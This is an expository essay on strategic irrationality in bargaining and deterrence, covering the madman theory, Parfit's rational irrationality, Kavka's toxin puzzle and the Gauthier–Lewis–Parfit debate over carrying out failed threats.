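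With seven towns left, the threshold is 1/128, which is below 1 per cent. So the first 14 rivals stay out, and a perfectly rational owner earns 28, without fighting, from towns where he would otherwise have earned nothing. Rivals begin to test him only in the last six towns.

This result depends on what kind of irrationality the rivals suspect. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that, in a long enough series of encounters, a small chance that a player is irrational in a suitably chosen way can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on him. The model therefore explains how a reputation for stubbornness can work, but not why rivals should suspect stubbornness in particular.

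Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul applied the idea to bargaining in 2000. In their model, either party may be an obstinate type who never accepts less than he has demanded. If the demands are incompatible, each party waits for the other to give in and looks more obstinate the longer he holds out.

For example, suppose two people are dividing $100, each demands $60, and delay reduces the value of a settlement by 10 per cent a month. Either can give in and take $40. Waiting costs each person about $4 a month and gains them an extra $20 if the other gives in first, so each is willing to wait only if the other gives in at a rate of about 20 per cent a month. In equilibrium, both give in at this rate, and the reputation for obstinacy of anyone who holds out grows at the same rate. A person who seemed 5 per cent likely to be obstinate at the start would seem certain to be so after about 15 months, and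 one who started at 1 per cent would take about 23 months.

But no rational person keeps waiting for someone who is certain never to give in, so both reputations for obstinacy have to reach certainty at the same moment. The person who starts at 1 per cent therefore has to catch up, which he does by giving in at the very beginning with probability 0.8. If he doesn't give in then, the chance that he is obstinate rises to 0.01/0.2, or 5 per cent, the same as the other person's. The person with the stronger reputation therefore expects 0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $40 = $56, while the other expects $40. Starting four percentage points higher in apparent obstinacy is worth $16 to the stronger person. If both start at 5 per cent, neither gives in at once, each expects only $40, and delay wastes a fifth of the money.

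Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory by introducing players who never moved from a fixed demand. The human participants imitated these demands, as the theory predicts, and some opened with demands low enough to accommodate the fixed ones. But they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the model predicts.

### The madman theory in foreign policy

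The best-known attempt to use these ideas is Richard Nixon's. According to a 1978 memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon called his plan the "Madman Theory". He wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war", and predicted that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. Nixon may have got the idea from the strategists. Ellsberg had given his lectures on blackmail and madness to a Harvard seminar run by Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's national security adviser, according to History News Network. Ellsberg did not believe he had influenced Nixon.

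Like any feigned madness, the plan could work only if opponents believed it. McManus reports that Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in a 2017 book on nuclear coercion, found that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea all failed to persuade their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

Donald Trump has also praised unpredictability, and in 2019 he claimed that an approach people had called "crazy" had brought North Korea to the negotiating table. McManus argues that it is too simple to ask whether the theory is true, because it depends on what kind of madness opponents see. They may think that a leader calculates rationally from extreme preferences, or that he sometimes acts without weighing the consequences. They may also think that his madness is confined to certain issues or provocations, or that it affects everything he does.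 Her table of predictions, with the case she chose for each, looks like this:

| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Confined to some situations** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| **Present in all situations** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

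If a leader is fanatical about only one region, an opponent can give way there without expecting a new demand next year. If the leader is fanatical about everything, a concession only strengthens him for the next dispute, so the opponent may prefer to fight now. If he attacks because of his moods, complying doesn't bring safety. Extreme preferences help a leader more than a quick temper does because they can make retaliation nearly certain, while some opponents will gamble that a hot-tempered leader will stay calm.

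British officials in 1938 did think Hitler mad in some sense. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, called him "half mad" on 3 September, but told his cabinet after meeting him that he showed "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that Britain gave way over the Sudetenland partly because officials believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler's extreme aims went no further than uniting Germans. The advantage can be short-lived, as it was for Hitler. After he occupied Prague in March 1939, officials could no longer hope that his aims were so limited, and Britain went to war over his next demand. Other things also influenced the outcome in each of McManus's four cases, so she presents them as a check that the theory is plausible.

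In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), McManus also carried out the first large statistical test of the theory. She used news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness, then looked at militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The figures below come from her 2020 correction to the article, which fixed an error in its measure of military power.

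In one part of the test, McManus examined whether a reputation for madness deters attackers, using 62,384 cases, each a pair of leaders in a given year. A dispute began in about 0.7 per cent of them. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were *more* likely to become targets. By the model's estimates, a yearly risk of 0.7 per cent would rise to about 6 per cent for a leader with a strong reputation and to about 1.1 per cent for one with a slight reputation. The result for strong reputations held when McManus left out quotations, used only non-American sources or compared only similar cases. This makes it less likely that hostile governments produced the pattern by calling their enemies mad, though a study of this kind can't rule out that the same conduct earned these leaders both the reputation and the attacks.

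In the other part, McManus examines whether the targets in 759 disputes responded with military action, as they did in 42 per cent of them. The estimates imply that if the leader who started a dispute had a strong reputation for madness, an average chance of a military response would rise from 42 to about 59 per cent. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the finding on deterrence, because only about 14 of the disputes were started by such a leader and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years.

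A slight reputation for madness did reduce resistance to one group of leaders, those who held less than about 40 per cent of the two states' combined military power. McManus explains this pattern by whether a leader can credibly promise peace. This fits the calculation with Ellsberg's payoffs, because a weak state is less able to exploit a concession by attacking later, so its opponent has less to fear from complying. McManus (2025), in a talk also titled *Crazy Like a Fox?*, again argued that perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong.

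These studies measure what happens to leaders whom others already consider mad. They don't show whether a sane leader could acquire the reputation on purpose, or limit it to the issue where he needs it.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) supports the theory more clearly than most earlier research. In five survey experiments, Schwartz found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. Experiments avoid the problem that real leaders with a reputation for madness differ from others in many other ways, but survey respondents don't face a real risk of war. He also found significant disadvantages at home, which could cancel the gains abroad. A leader could try to limit these disadvantages by assuring voters that he is sane, but his adversaries would hear this too and might believe it.

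## Rational irrationality: Parfit's argument

Schelling studied how an opponent responds to a bargainer's irrationality, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the bargainer's later acts are themselves rational. Parfit (1984) asked whether they are in *Reasons and Persons*, while testing what he called the Self-interest Theory, or S. According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, which is that his own life go as well as possible for him. S therefore implies that it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself.

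Parfit calls a person "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He need not be selfish. He may help his friends because he loves them, as long as he doesn't believe that doing so will make his own life worse. According to S, this is the most rational disposition anyone can have.

### The robber, the driver and the writer

In Parfit's case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a man breaks into a house whose owner keeps gold in a safe. The owner has called the police, but they will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens the safe within five minutes. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. If the owner refuses, the robber may well kill one child to show that his threat against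 the others is serious.

The owner has read *The Strategy of Conflict* and has a drug at hand that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room and saying, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks the robber to go on.

No threat can now make the owner open the safe, because he no longer takes the best available option. The robber gains nothing by carrying out his threats, and can only flee. He also has less reason to kill the family, because the drugged owner is unlikely to note the number of the robber's car. The owner may hurt someone before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, so this risk is much smaller than the earlier one.

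Parfit's stranded driver would benefit from being honest rather than mad. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He offers the stranger a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He is "transparent", meaning he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also never self-denying, so he knows that he won't pay once he is home, when paying would only make him worse off. The stranger can see this and leaves him in the desert. The stranger would have rescued him if he had been trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep his promises even when this was worse for him.

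Parfit argued that the driver cannot simply decide to pay, even though deciding to would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the driver can sincerely decide to pay, he must believe that he will sometimes do what is worse for him, and so he already expects to have a different disposition.

Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. She is a hedonist about self-interest, meaning she thinks a life goes better only by being happier. If she worked less, she would be happier, though her books would be slightly worse. But she would reliably work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her.

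For example, suppose that Kate's work gives her 10 units of happiness a year and her collapses take away 3. If she cared less, she would never collapse, but her work would give her only 4. Her strong desire is therefore better for her, since it leaves her with 7 units rather than 4. Yet whenever she works herself to exhaustion, she gives up some happiness to improve a book, and by her own standards the improvement doesn't make up for the loss.

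The robbery shows that even gross irrationality can be worth having, and Parfit thought that any plausible theory of rationality would approve of taking the drug. The driver's case shows that a sane person who always pursues his own interest can end up worse off as a result, even when nobody threatens him. In both cases the benefit depends on how somebody else responds. Kate's case extends the idea beyond bargaining, because she has no opponent and nobody needs to know what she is like.

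### The argument

The argument about S has five premises:

1. Each person's supreme rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible.
2. It is irrational for a person to do what he believes will be worse for himself.
3. Some people's lives would go worse if they were never self-denying than if they had some other disposition that they could acquire or keep.
4. Acquiring or keeping a disposition is something a person does, so the second premise applies to it too.
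5. A person with the better disposition will sometimes do what he believes will be worse for himself.

The first two premises state S, and the third and fifth describe people like Kate and the driver. According to S, such people should therefore make themselves disposed to act in ways that are irrational by S's own standard. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". Kate can say that her exhausting work is irrational but she is not, because she acts on a desire that it would be irrational for her to lose.

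The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Kate could have the full 10 units if she kept her strong desire and stopped work in time. Parfit first had her answer that a person's desires and dispositions cause what she does, so with these desires she will overwork. For readers who reject this determinism, he gave a weaker answer, that Kate could stop by an effort of will, but this would be very hard, and she could make it easier only by caring less. She is then irrational "only in a very weak sense". This seems right for someone who can't moderate her ambition. But many people learn to rest without losing interest in their work, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

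### Why S survives

Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for an individual if trying to achieve the aims it gives him makes him achieve them less well. He was interested in cases in which a person can succeed in never doing what is worse for him and still have a worse life, because his disposition harms him. He set aside cases in which someone pursues his interests badly, such as a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and is often wrong, because the fault there lies with the person rather than the theory.

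Parfit thought the self-interest theory (S) was indirectly self-defeating for most people during most of their lives, but denied that this refuted it. According to S, the most rational disposition is to be never self-denying, but a person's aim is a good life, not a rational character. If another disposition would give him a better life, S implies that he should acquire it. If he doesn't, he suffers because he has failed to follow S. Parfit compared him to a patient who ignores his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate and dies as a result. The patient's death is no reason to criticise the doctor.

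A critic could reply that no theory can demand the impossible, and that people like Kate can't avoid acting irrationally. Parfit answered that in the robbery case, it would be irrational for the owner not to take the drug, but if he takes it, he will act irrationally. Any plausible theory has this result, so it is not an objection to S in particular.

A theory is directly self-defeating for an individual if successfully following it is certain to make him achieve its aims less well. The self-interest theory (S) can't be self-defeating in this way. Someone who successfully follows S always does whichever available act is best for himself, so no other series of acts could have given him a better life.

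But S can be directly self-defeating for a group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two people separately about a joint crime. Each gets ten years if both confess and two years if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve years. Confessing saves each of them two years whatever the other does, but if both follow S and confess, each spends eight more years in prison than if both had kept silent. The harm here comes from the acts themselves, so it is not enough to reply that S recommends a different disposition. Sauchelli defends S differently in *Introduction to the Collection*, a guide to essays on Parfit's book, arguing that S is a theory of what is rational for one person, so a bad result for a group need not refute it.

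### When S recommends believing something else

The driver may be unable to become trustworthy while he still believes that keeping a costly promise is irrational. S would then imply that he should change this belief, perhaps by paying a hypnotist to change it and make him forget why he wanted it changed. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that everyone should stop believing it. A self-effacing theory need not be self-defeating, because people who follow it may still achieve their aims. It also need not be false, just as the Earth would not be flat merely because someone would benefit from believing that it was.

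Some philosophers hoped to show in this way that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is against one's own interests. They argued that if S itself implies that people should believe this, the belief must be correct. Parfit replied that the belief contradicts S, so it is false if S is true, and a false S can't support it.

He also gave a counterexample about threats, which he called "My Slavery". Two people who are transparent and never self-denying share an island. One makes himself a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can make himself a "threat-ignorer", who believes that it is always rational to ignore threats. The master can see the change and doesn't want to die, so he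 stops making threats.

Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment that his former slave has changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless the man gives him a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit held that it was rational to acquire the belief but irrational to act on it, because refusing was disastrous for the former slave and better for nobody. Suppose that freedom is worth 100 to the former slave, slavery 10 and death 0. If he expects a 5 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, becoming a threat-ignorer raises his expected payoff from 10 to 95. But when the mistake happens, he gets 0 if he refuses and at least 10 if he complies.

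In an endnote, Parfit considered a way to save the principle that a belief is correct if S recommends having it. Once the master has repeated his threat, the belief no longer benefits the former slave, so S no longer recommends it, and the case is no longer a counterexample. But by the same reasoning, once the driver is safely home, S no longer recommends that he believe in keeping his promise, so the principle can't show that he should pay.

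Parfit found a similar pattern in morality. In one of his cases, a criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. Parfit argued that the man ought to allow the filming, but that his later crimes will still be wrong. In a note added in 1987, Parfit called the example defective, because the man could end the blackmail without wrongdoing by letting the criminal ruin his career. He suggested changing the case so that the criminal can damage but not ruin the man's career, and so can always threaten to damage it further.

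### Whether the drugged man acts

The drugged owner may seem no more an agent than someone having a seizure. If so, he has only disabled himself, like the target who breaks the hand he signs cheques with, and nothing he does afterwards is rational or irrational. Parfit didn't discuss this objection, but his description partly answers it, because the owner understands the threat, speaks to the robber and gives a reason, although a terrible one. Even if the owner isn't really acting, Kate and the former slave are, because they know what they are doing and could explain why.

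The case also depends on the drug disrupting the owner's reasoning while leaving his love for his children intact, so that he irrationally moves from loving them to asking for their deaths. A drug that made him indifferent to them would stop the threat just as well, but his refusal might then be rational on theories that judge an act only by whether it serves the person's present desires.

In a later paper, *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit distinguished between the reasons that facts give people and the rationality of their acts, which depends on their beliefs. Someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into a canal, although he has no reason to. The owner may be in the opposite position when he refuses to open the safe, since refusing may be the best thing he could do even though he doesn't do it for a good reason. The coconut case is therefore a clearer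 example of an irrational act, because the act is disastrous and the man knows it.

Parfit's argument doesn't depend on any one kind of change. Kate doesn't need to change her beliefs about rationality, and still thinks she should rest. The driver needs a firm tendency to keep promises, which may require a new belief. The owner loses control of his reasoning for a while.

### How much depends on transparency

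Kate would benefit from her strong desire even if nobody could tell she had it, but the other cases depend on what other people can see. Parfit added in an endnote that the owner's case works only if he cannot convincingly fake irrationality. If he could, he would get the same protection without the risk of hurting his children. Parfit likewise accepted that someone who can deceive others may do best by seeming trustworthy and secretly breaking his promises.

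Complete transparency isn't necessary, though. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000 to the driver and the reward is $100. If strangers always recognise an honest driver, he gains $900. A dishonest driver gains $1,000 if he fools the stranger and nothing if he doesn't, so he does better only if he succeeds more than nine times in ten. If strangers believe even an honest driver only half the time, the dishonest driver does better by succeeding more than 45 per cent of the time.

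In an appendix, Parfit imagined a world in which nobody can deceive anyone. Each person there would probably do better by becoming trustworthy, and everyone would gain if all did so, because they could make mutually beneficial agreements. Threat-fulfillers gain at other people's expense, and gain most where nobody ignores threats, while threat-ignorers only avoid losing to them. Parfit thought each person might gain by becoming both, although everyone could end up worse off if all did so, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

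Parfit recognised that these dispositions are harder to demonstrate in the actual world. Someone who only wanted a reputation for ignoring threats would also ignore one when the harm to him was small, so others learn little about what he would do if the harm were great.

### What Parfit added to Schelling

Parfit claimed little originality for this part of his book. He called the chapter "dreary" and said he could not avoid "repeating what has been shown to be true". The idea of the drug came from Schelling. But Schelling's remark that it can be rational to *wish* to be less rational concerns only whether it is rational to have the trait. Parfit separated that question from whether each act the trait produces is rational.

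The two judgments can differ because they depend on different effects. A disposition can bring benefits before its owner acts on it, as when a stranger offers the driver a lift or a master stops making threats. It can also bring benefits that have nothing to do with other people, such as Kate's pleasure in her work. A later act can't change benefits that the agent already has, so Parfit judged the act by what it would still bring about. Sauchelli summarises the argument as showing that it may sometimes be rational to act irrationally, which obscures this distinction. Parfit claimed that it can be rational to *cause oneself* to act irrationally, and that the acts remain irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

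## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Gauthier's view is most surprising when applied to threats. When a deterrent threat fails, the person who made it can back down or do harm that no longer prevents anything. Subgame perfection requires every choice to be the best one given what can still follow from it, so he must back down. But someone who expects to back down may be unable to make the threat sincerely, and a sincere threat may have been his best protection.

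Suppose a country's leaders value peace at 100, an unanswered attack at 20, and an attack followed by retaliation at 0, because retaliating would kill many more people and protect nobody. They put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent if they don't intend to retaliate and 5 per cent if they do. The enemy has good spies, so the leaders can't bluff.

| | Expected value |
|---|---|
| **Before any attack:** no intention to retaliate | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 |
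| **Before any attack:** intend to retaliate, and do so if attacked | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 |
| **After an attack:** hold back | 20 |
| **After an attack:** retaliate | 0 |

Adopting the policy raises the leaders' expected payoff by 35, but carrying it out after an attack makes them 20 worse off, even though their values haven't changed. When they adopted the policy, they had only a 5 per cent chance of having to retaliate, so the possible loss of 20 reduced the policy's value by just 1. They would do best, with an expected payoff of 96, if they sincerely intended to retaliate and then held back, but they can't plan to do both.

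The philosopher David Lewis sorted the possible answers in an essay on nuclear deterrence, *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis, 1984). Anthony Kenny had concluded that it is wrong to form the intention to retaliate, because retaliating would be wrong. Gauthier argued that retaliating is rational because it is rational to form the intention. Gregory Kavka and Lewis held that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

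### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, was mainly concerned with morality. He defined a "special deterrent situation" by four conditions:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, a defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
- This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
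- If the offence occurred anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka thought such situations would be rare, because a defender can usually bluff. But strategists often claimed that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really means to retaliate. If they were right, the nuclear standoff might be such a situation.

His argument for forming the intention assumes that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences when a very great harm is at stake. He limited this assumption to cases where doing anything else would probably lead to serious injustice and the recommended act carries only a small risk that the person will do something inherently evil. Even someone who thinks that killing innocent people is always wrong could accept this limited assumption. Under this assumption, the defender should form the intention, although by the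 fourth condition he should not act on it.

This conflicts with what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since a man who is about to commit a murder when his victim dies of a heart attack is as bad as a murderer. Kavka replied that the principle judges an intention only by the intended act, which is usually reasonable because intentions rarely have any other important effects. But a deterrent intention has "autonomous effects", which don't depend on anyone carrying it out. In the example, the intention adds 36 to the leaders' expected value by making an attack less likely, and subtracts 1 through the chance of retaliation. The defender may also have no desire to retaliate, whereas the would-be murderer wants his victim dead.

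Kavka then argued that a rational and good defender cannot form this intention. A good defender treats conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for him, and if he is also rational, he won't be disposed to retaliate. A vengeful leader can form the intention, and so can do the right thing in situations where a better person can't.

A good defender might therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, for instance by undergoing re-education that makes him care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Strategists had suggested letting a machine or a vengeful agent decide whether to retaliate, and Kavka pointed out that a person's own future self could serve the same purpose. By the same reasoning, it could be wrong for an already vengeful leader to reform.

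Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because a person who acts justifiably keeps his integrity. Kavka answered that a person can also lose his virtue by justifiably starting a process that later makes him worse. This seems right, and it has the same structure as Parfit's account of the drugged father.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) poses the problem without an enemy or moral stakes. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. If they have the intention at midnight, the money will be in their account hours before they are due to drink the toxin, and they are free to change their mind once they have it.

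He can get the money without drinking the toxin, as long as he intends to drink it. But he knows in advance that once midnight has passed, drinking it can only make him ill, so it is hard to see how he can intend to. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention just by deciding to. This is puzzling because drinking from a vial is well within their power.

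The million dollars is what philosophers call a "state-given" reason. *Reasons to Intend* explains that such a reason comes from the value of being in a state of mind, not from the value of acting on it. Beliefs can have state-given reasons too. A bribe gives someone a reason to want to believe that the Earth is flat, but he can't come to believe it just by accepting the money.

If intentions work in the same way, the leaders in the deterrence example have a practical problem as well as a moral one. They can see that the intention to retaliate would raise their prospects from 60 to 95, but they can't form it merely because it would be useful. To form it, they would have to change their values or their beliefs about what is rational.

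### Gauthier's first answer and Lewis's reply

Gauthier's solution, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), was that the leaders would have a good reason to retaliate. The argument has three steps:

1. It is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence if it has the highest expected value, counting the cost of retaliating if it fails.
2. A person who accepts a policy as rational can't consistently reject the actions that it requires.
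3. If the policy was rational, it is therefore rational to retaliate when it fails.

The leaders should retaliate, on this view, because 95 is more than 60, although by then the choice is between 0 and 20.

Lewis accepted the first step but rejected the second. "To form an intention today is one thing," he wrote. "To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He saw no inconsistency in approving of forming the intention and disapproving of the retaliation, even though the intention may unfortunately cause the retaliation.

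In a footnote, Lewis gave Gauthier's side a better argument. Muttering "I shall" doesn't create an intention, so to make himself intend to retaliate, a leader has to give himself a desire that would motivate him to do it. Retaliating then satisfies that desire, so it seems rational after all. Lewis replied that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it serves that one desire at the expense of everything else the leader wants.

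Lewis also asked what to think of the people who stand ready to retaliate. If the intention to retaliate really is necessary to protect their country, they did right to form it and are their country's benefactors. But they are now prepared to massacre millions of people for nothing, and most of those people are subjects of a dictatorship who had no part in the attack. Lewis called such a man "a strange mixture of good and evil" and thought that description was enough. Only someone who had to send the whole man to heaven or hell would need a single verdict on him. Lewis therefore judged the agent separately from his acts, and allowed separate judgments of different sides of the agent.

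Lewis doubted that the paradox applied to American nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a president wouldn't know how much of his country was left or whether the enemy had fired all its missiles. A counterattack on the remaining missiles might save the survivors, so the president could never be sure that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance. Lewis thought that the intention to retaliate only if it seemed right would be frightening enough to deter an attack. In Schelling's terms, a country that announced this intention would be giving a warning rather than making a threat. This is a strong reason not to base nuclear policy on the paradox, but it doesn't solve the paradox for a threatener who knows that retaliation would be useless.

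### Gauthier changes his mind about threats

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence but still held that it can be rational to act against one's interests at the time. He now distinguished threats from assurances, which are sincere statements that one will do something the other person wants.

His example of an assurance involves two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. If the neighbour expects him not to return it, both harvest alone. Suppose the help is worth 30 to the first farmer and returning it leaves him 10 worse off. He then gains 20 if he can give a sincere assurance and keep it, and nothing if he can't.

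Gauthier concluded that it is rational to keep an assurance if the person who gave it is still better off than if he had given none. The farmer meets this condition, because a payoff of 20 is better than 0. Gauthier also thought it rational to drink the toxin, because a person who intends to drink it and does so ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than getting neither. He added that it would clearly be rational to spend a miserable night tied to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this were the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink the toxin would earn the same money without the miserable night.

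The test gives a different result for threats. Suppose the two farms share a lane, and the farmer who lives further along it stops helping to maintain the shared part, knowing that the nearer farmer needs it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. Without the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. The leaders' threat also fails the test. An enemy who attacks despite the threat would presumably have attacked without it, and the leaders would then have 20 instead of 0.

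In 1984 Gauthier argued that a threatener whose threat has failed should ask whether making it was reasonable given what he knew at the time. In 1994 Gauthier objected that this test ignores what the threatener has learned since. The threatener made the threat because he believed it was his best course, and now that it has failed, he knows it wasn't.

This stricter test also rules out some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, a person who exchanges help has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with 8 and otherwise gets 0. His expected payoff is therefore 6.4, compared with 5 if there is no exchange. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so by the test he would break it. The other person gets 10 if he helps and is helped in return, 0 if he helps and is not, and 9 if he doesn't help. An assurance that will be kept only if the first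 person is lucky is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, less than the 9 he gets by not helping, so he refuses to help.

Gauthier's remedy was to judge whole policies instead of single threats or assurances. Suppose a firm has a policy of starting a price war with any rival that cuts its prices. The policy deters nine of its ten rivals, which saves the firm 5 each time, and a war with the tenth costs it 8 more than tolerating the price cut. If it fights, it is 45 − 8 = 37 better off than without the policy, so fighting is rational. But if the war cost 100 more, the firm would be 55 worse off than without the policy. Fighting would then be irrational, and a rational firm could not sincerely threaten it.

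Gauthier called a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the threatener. No policy can offset such a loss, so he concluded that a rational person can't sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, however useful it might be.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit argued in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that no version of Gauthier's view gives Gauthier the results he wants. The original version implies that it is rational to act on a disposition if one reasonably believed that acquiring it would make one's life go better. The former slave who refused his armed master a coconut therefore acted rationally, though he knew that both of them would die. Gauthier accepted this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). If the master had good reason to become a threat-fulfiller, he also acted rationally in setting off the bomb, and the only mistake either man made would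 be the master's lapse of memory.

Gauthier later added that a person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life better. A disposition that is about to kill him usually fails this condition, so the former slave can hand over the coconut. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition did improve his life on the whole, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse and die. Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man would soon be free if he gave way, and he gains nothing by refusing.

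The same objection applies to the firm's price war. The firm keeps what it saved on the other nine rivals whether or not it fights the tenth. If fighting would deter future price cuts, it may be worthwhile, but then we can explain why it is rational without Gauthier's theory.

Gauthier could avoid these cases by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still beneficial. Parfit argued that this would undermine Gauthier's defence of promises. The farmer benefits from being trustworthy while he is asking for help, but once his crops are in and he is leaving for Florida, he would do better to lose the disposition. The revised view therefore no longer implies that he should keep his word. Gauthier can defend the farmer only by counting past benefits, which would also commit him to defending the man who dies carrying out his threat over a coconut.

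Parfit also agreed with Lewis that a policy does not require the actions that may follow from it. Successful deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate, because if it succeeds, nobody retaliates. When a useful disposition does lead to harmful acts, they are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". A person can consistently think it best to arrange things so that he might act in this way, and still think the act irrational.

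Gauthier had said that the drugged father's crazy acts in Parfit's robbery case are rational because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit tested this view by supposing that the robber sees the father take the drug and knows what it does. If the father then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view the act is still rational, because it results from a disposition that protects him.

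### When threat-fulfillers meet threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons* and the 2001 essay, Parfit used threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers to test Gauthier's view. A simple model shows how much the value of each disposition depends on the other person's disposition. In each encounter, one person can threaten the other. Both start with 100, a successful threat transfers 20 to the threatener, and carrying out a threat leaves both with 0. They can see each other's dispositions, but one time in ten a threat-fulfiller mistakenly threatens someone who ignores threats. Each cell shows the average payoff for the potential threatener, then for the target.

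| | Target gives in to credible threats | Target ignores threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Other person never carries out costly threats** | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| **Other person always carries out threats** | 120, 80 | 90, 90 |

In the top row nothing happens, because the target can see that a threat would be empty. A threat-fulfiller gains 20 from anyone who gives in and loses 10 on average with anyone who doesn't. If a fraction *s* of the people he meets ignore threats, he can expect 120 − 30*s*. That exceeds 100, the payoff when nothing happens, only if *s* is below two thirds, so his disposition benefits him only when enough people give in.

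A threat-ignorer gets 90 instead of 80 when he meets a threat-fulfiller. His disposition makes no difference when he meets anyone else, so it benefits him more when more people carry out their threats. If threat-fulfillers made mistakes more than one time in five, he would do better to give in.

Parfit thought that everyone could be worse off if everyone had both dispositions. In this model, each person would then average 90 instead of the 100 he would get if nobody carried out threats. But unlike a prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, he could do better by changing his own behaviour. If he stopped carrying out threats, he would get 100 as a potential threatener.

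These results change if nobody can recognise a threat-ignorer. A threat-fulfiller who threatens everyone then gets 120 from each person who gives in and 0 from each who refuses, so he gains only if fewer than one in six refuse. While refusals are that rare, a threat-ignorer who is threatened gets 0, when he would have got 80 by giving in. His refusal makes threats less profitable, but this mostly benefits other people. If more than one in six refuse, threat-fulfillers lose by making threats, so threat-ignorers are safe.

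Gauthier suggested that rational people might adopt a policy of resisting threats. If so, threats might never be rational in a world where everyone was fully rational, although assurances would be. It might still be rational to threaten people who aren't fully rational. His suggestion fits the model, but it doesn't settle what a threat-ignorer should do when someone threatens him by mistake.

### The premise that divides them

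Gauthier's best answer to his critics starts from the fact that nobody can choose both to intend to drink the toxin and not to drink it. A person can choose only between intending to drink, which brings the million dollars and a day's illness, and not intending to. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit can agree that the first is better. But someone who thinks drinking would be irrational can't form the intention just by deciding to. He has to make himself irrational by his own standards, perhaps with a drug or a hypnotist, whereas a person who reasons as Gauthier recommends can simply decide to drink.

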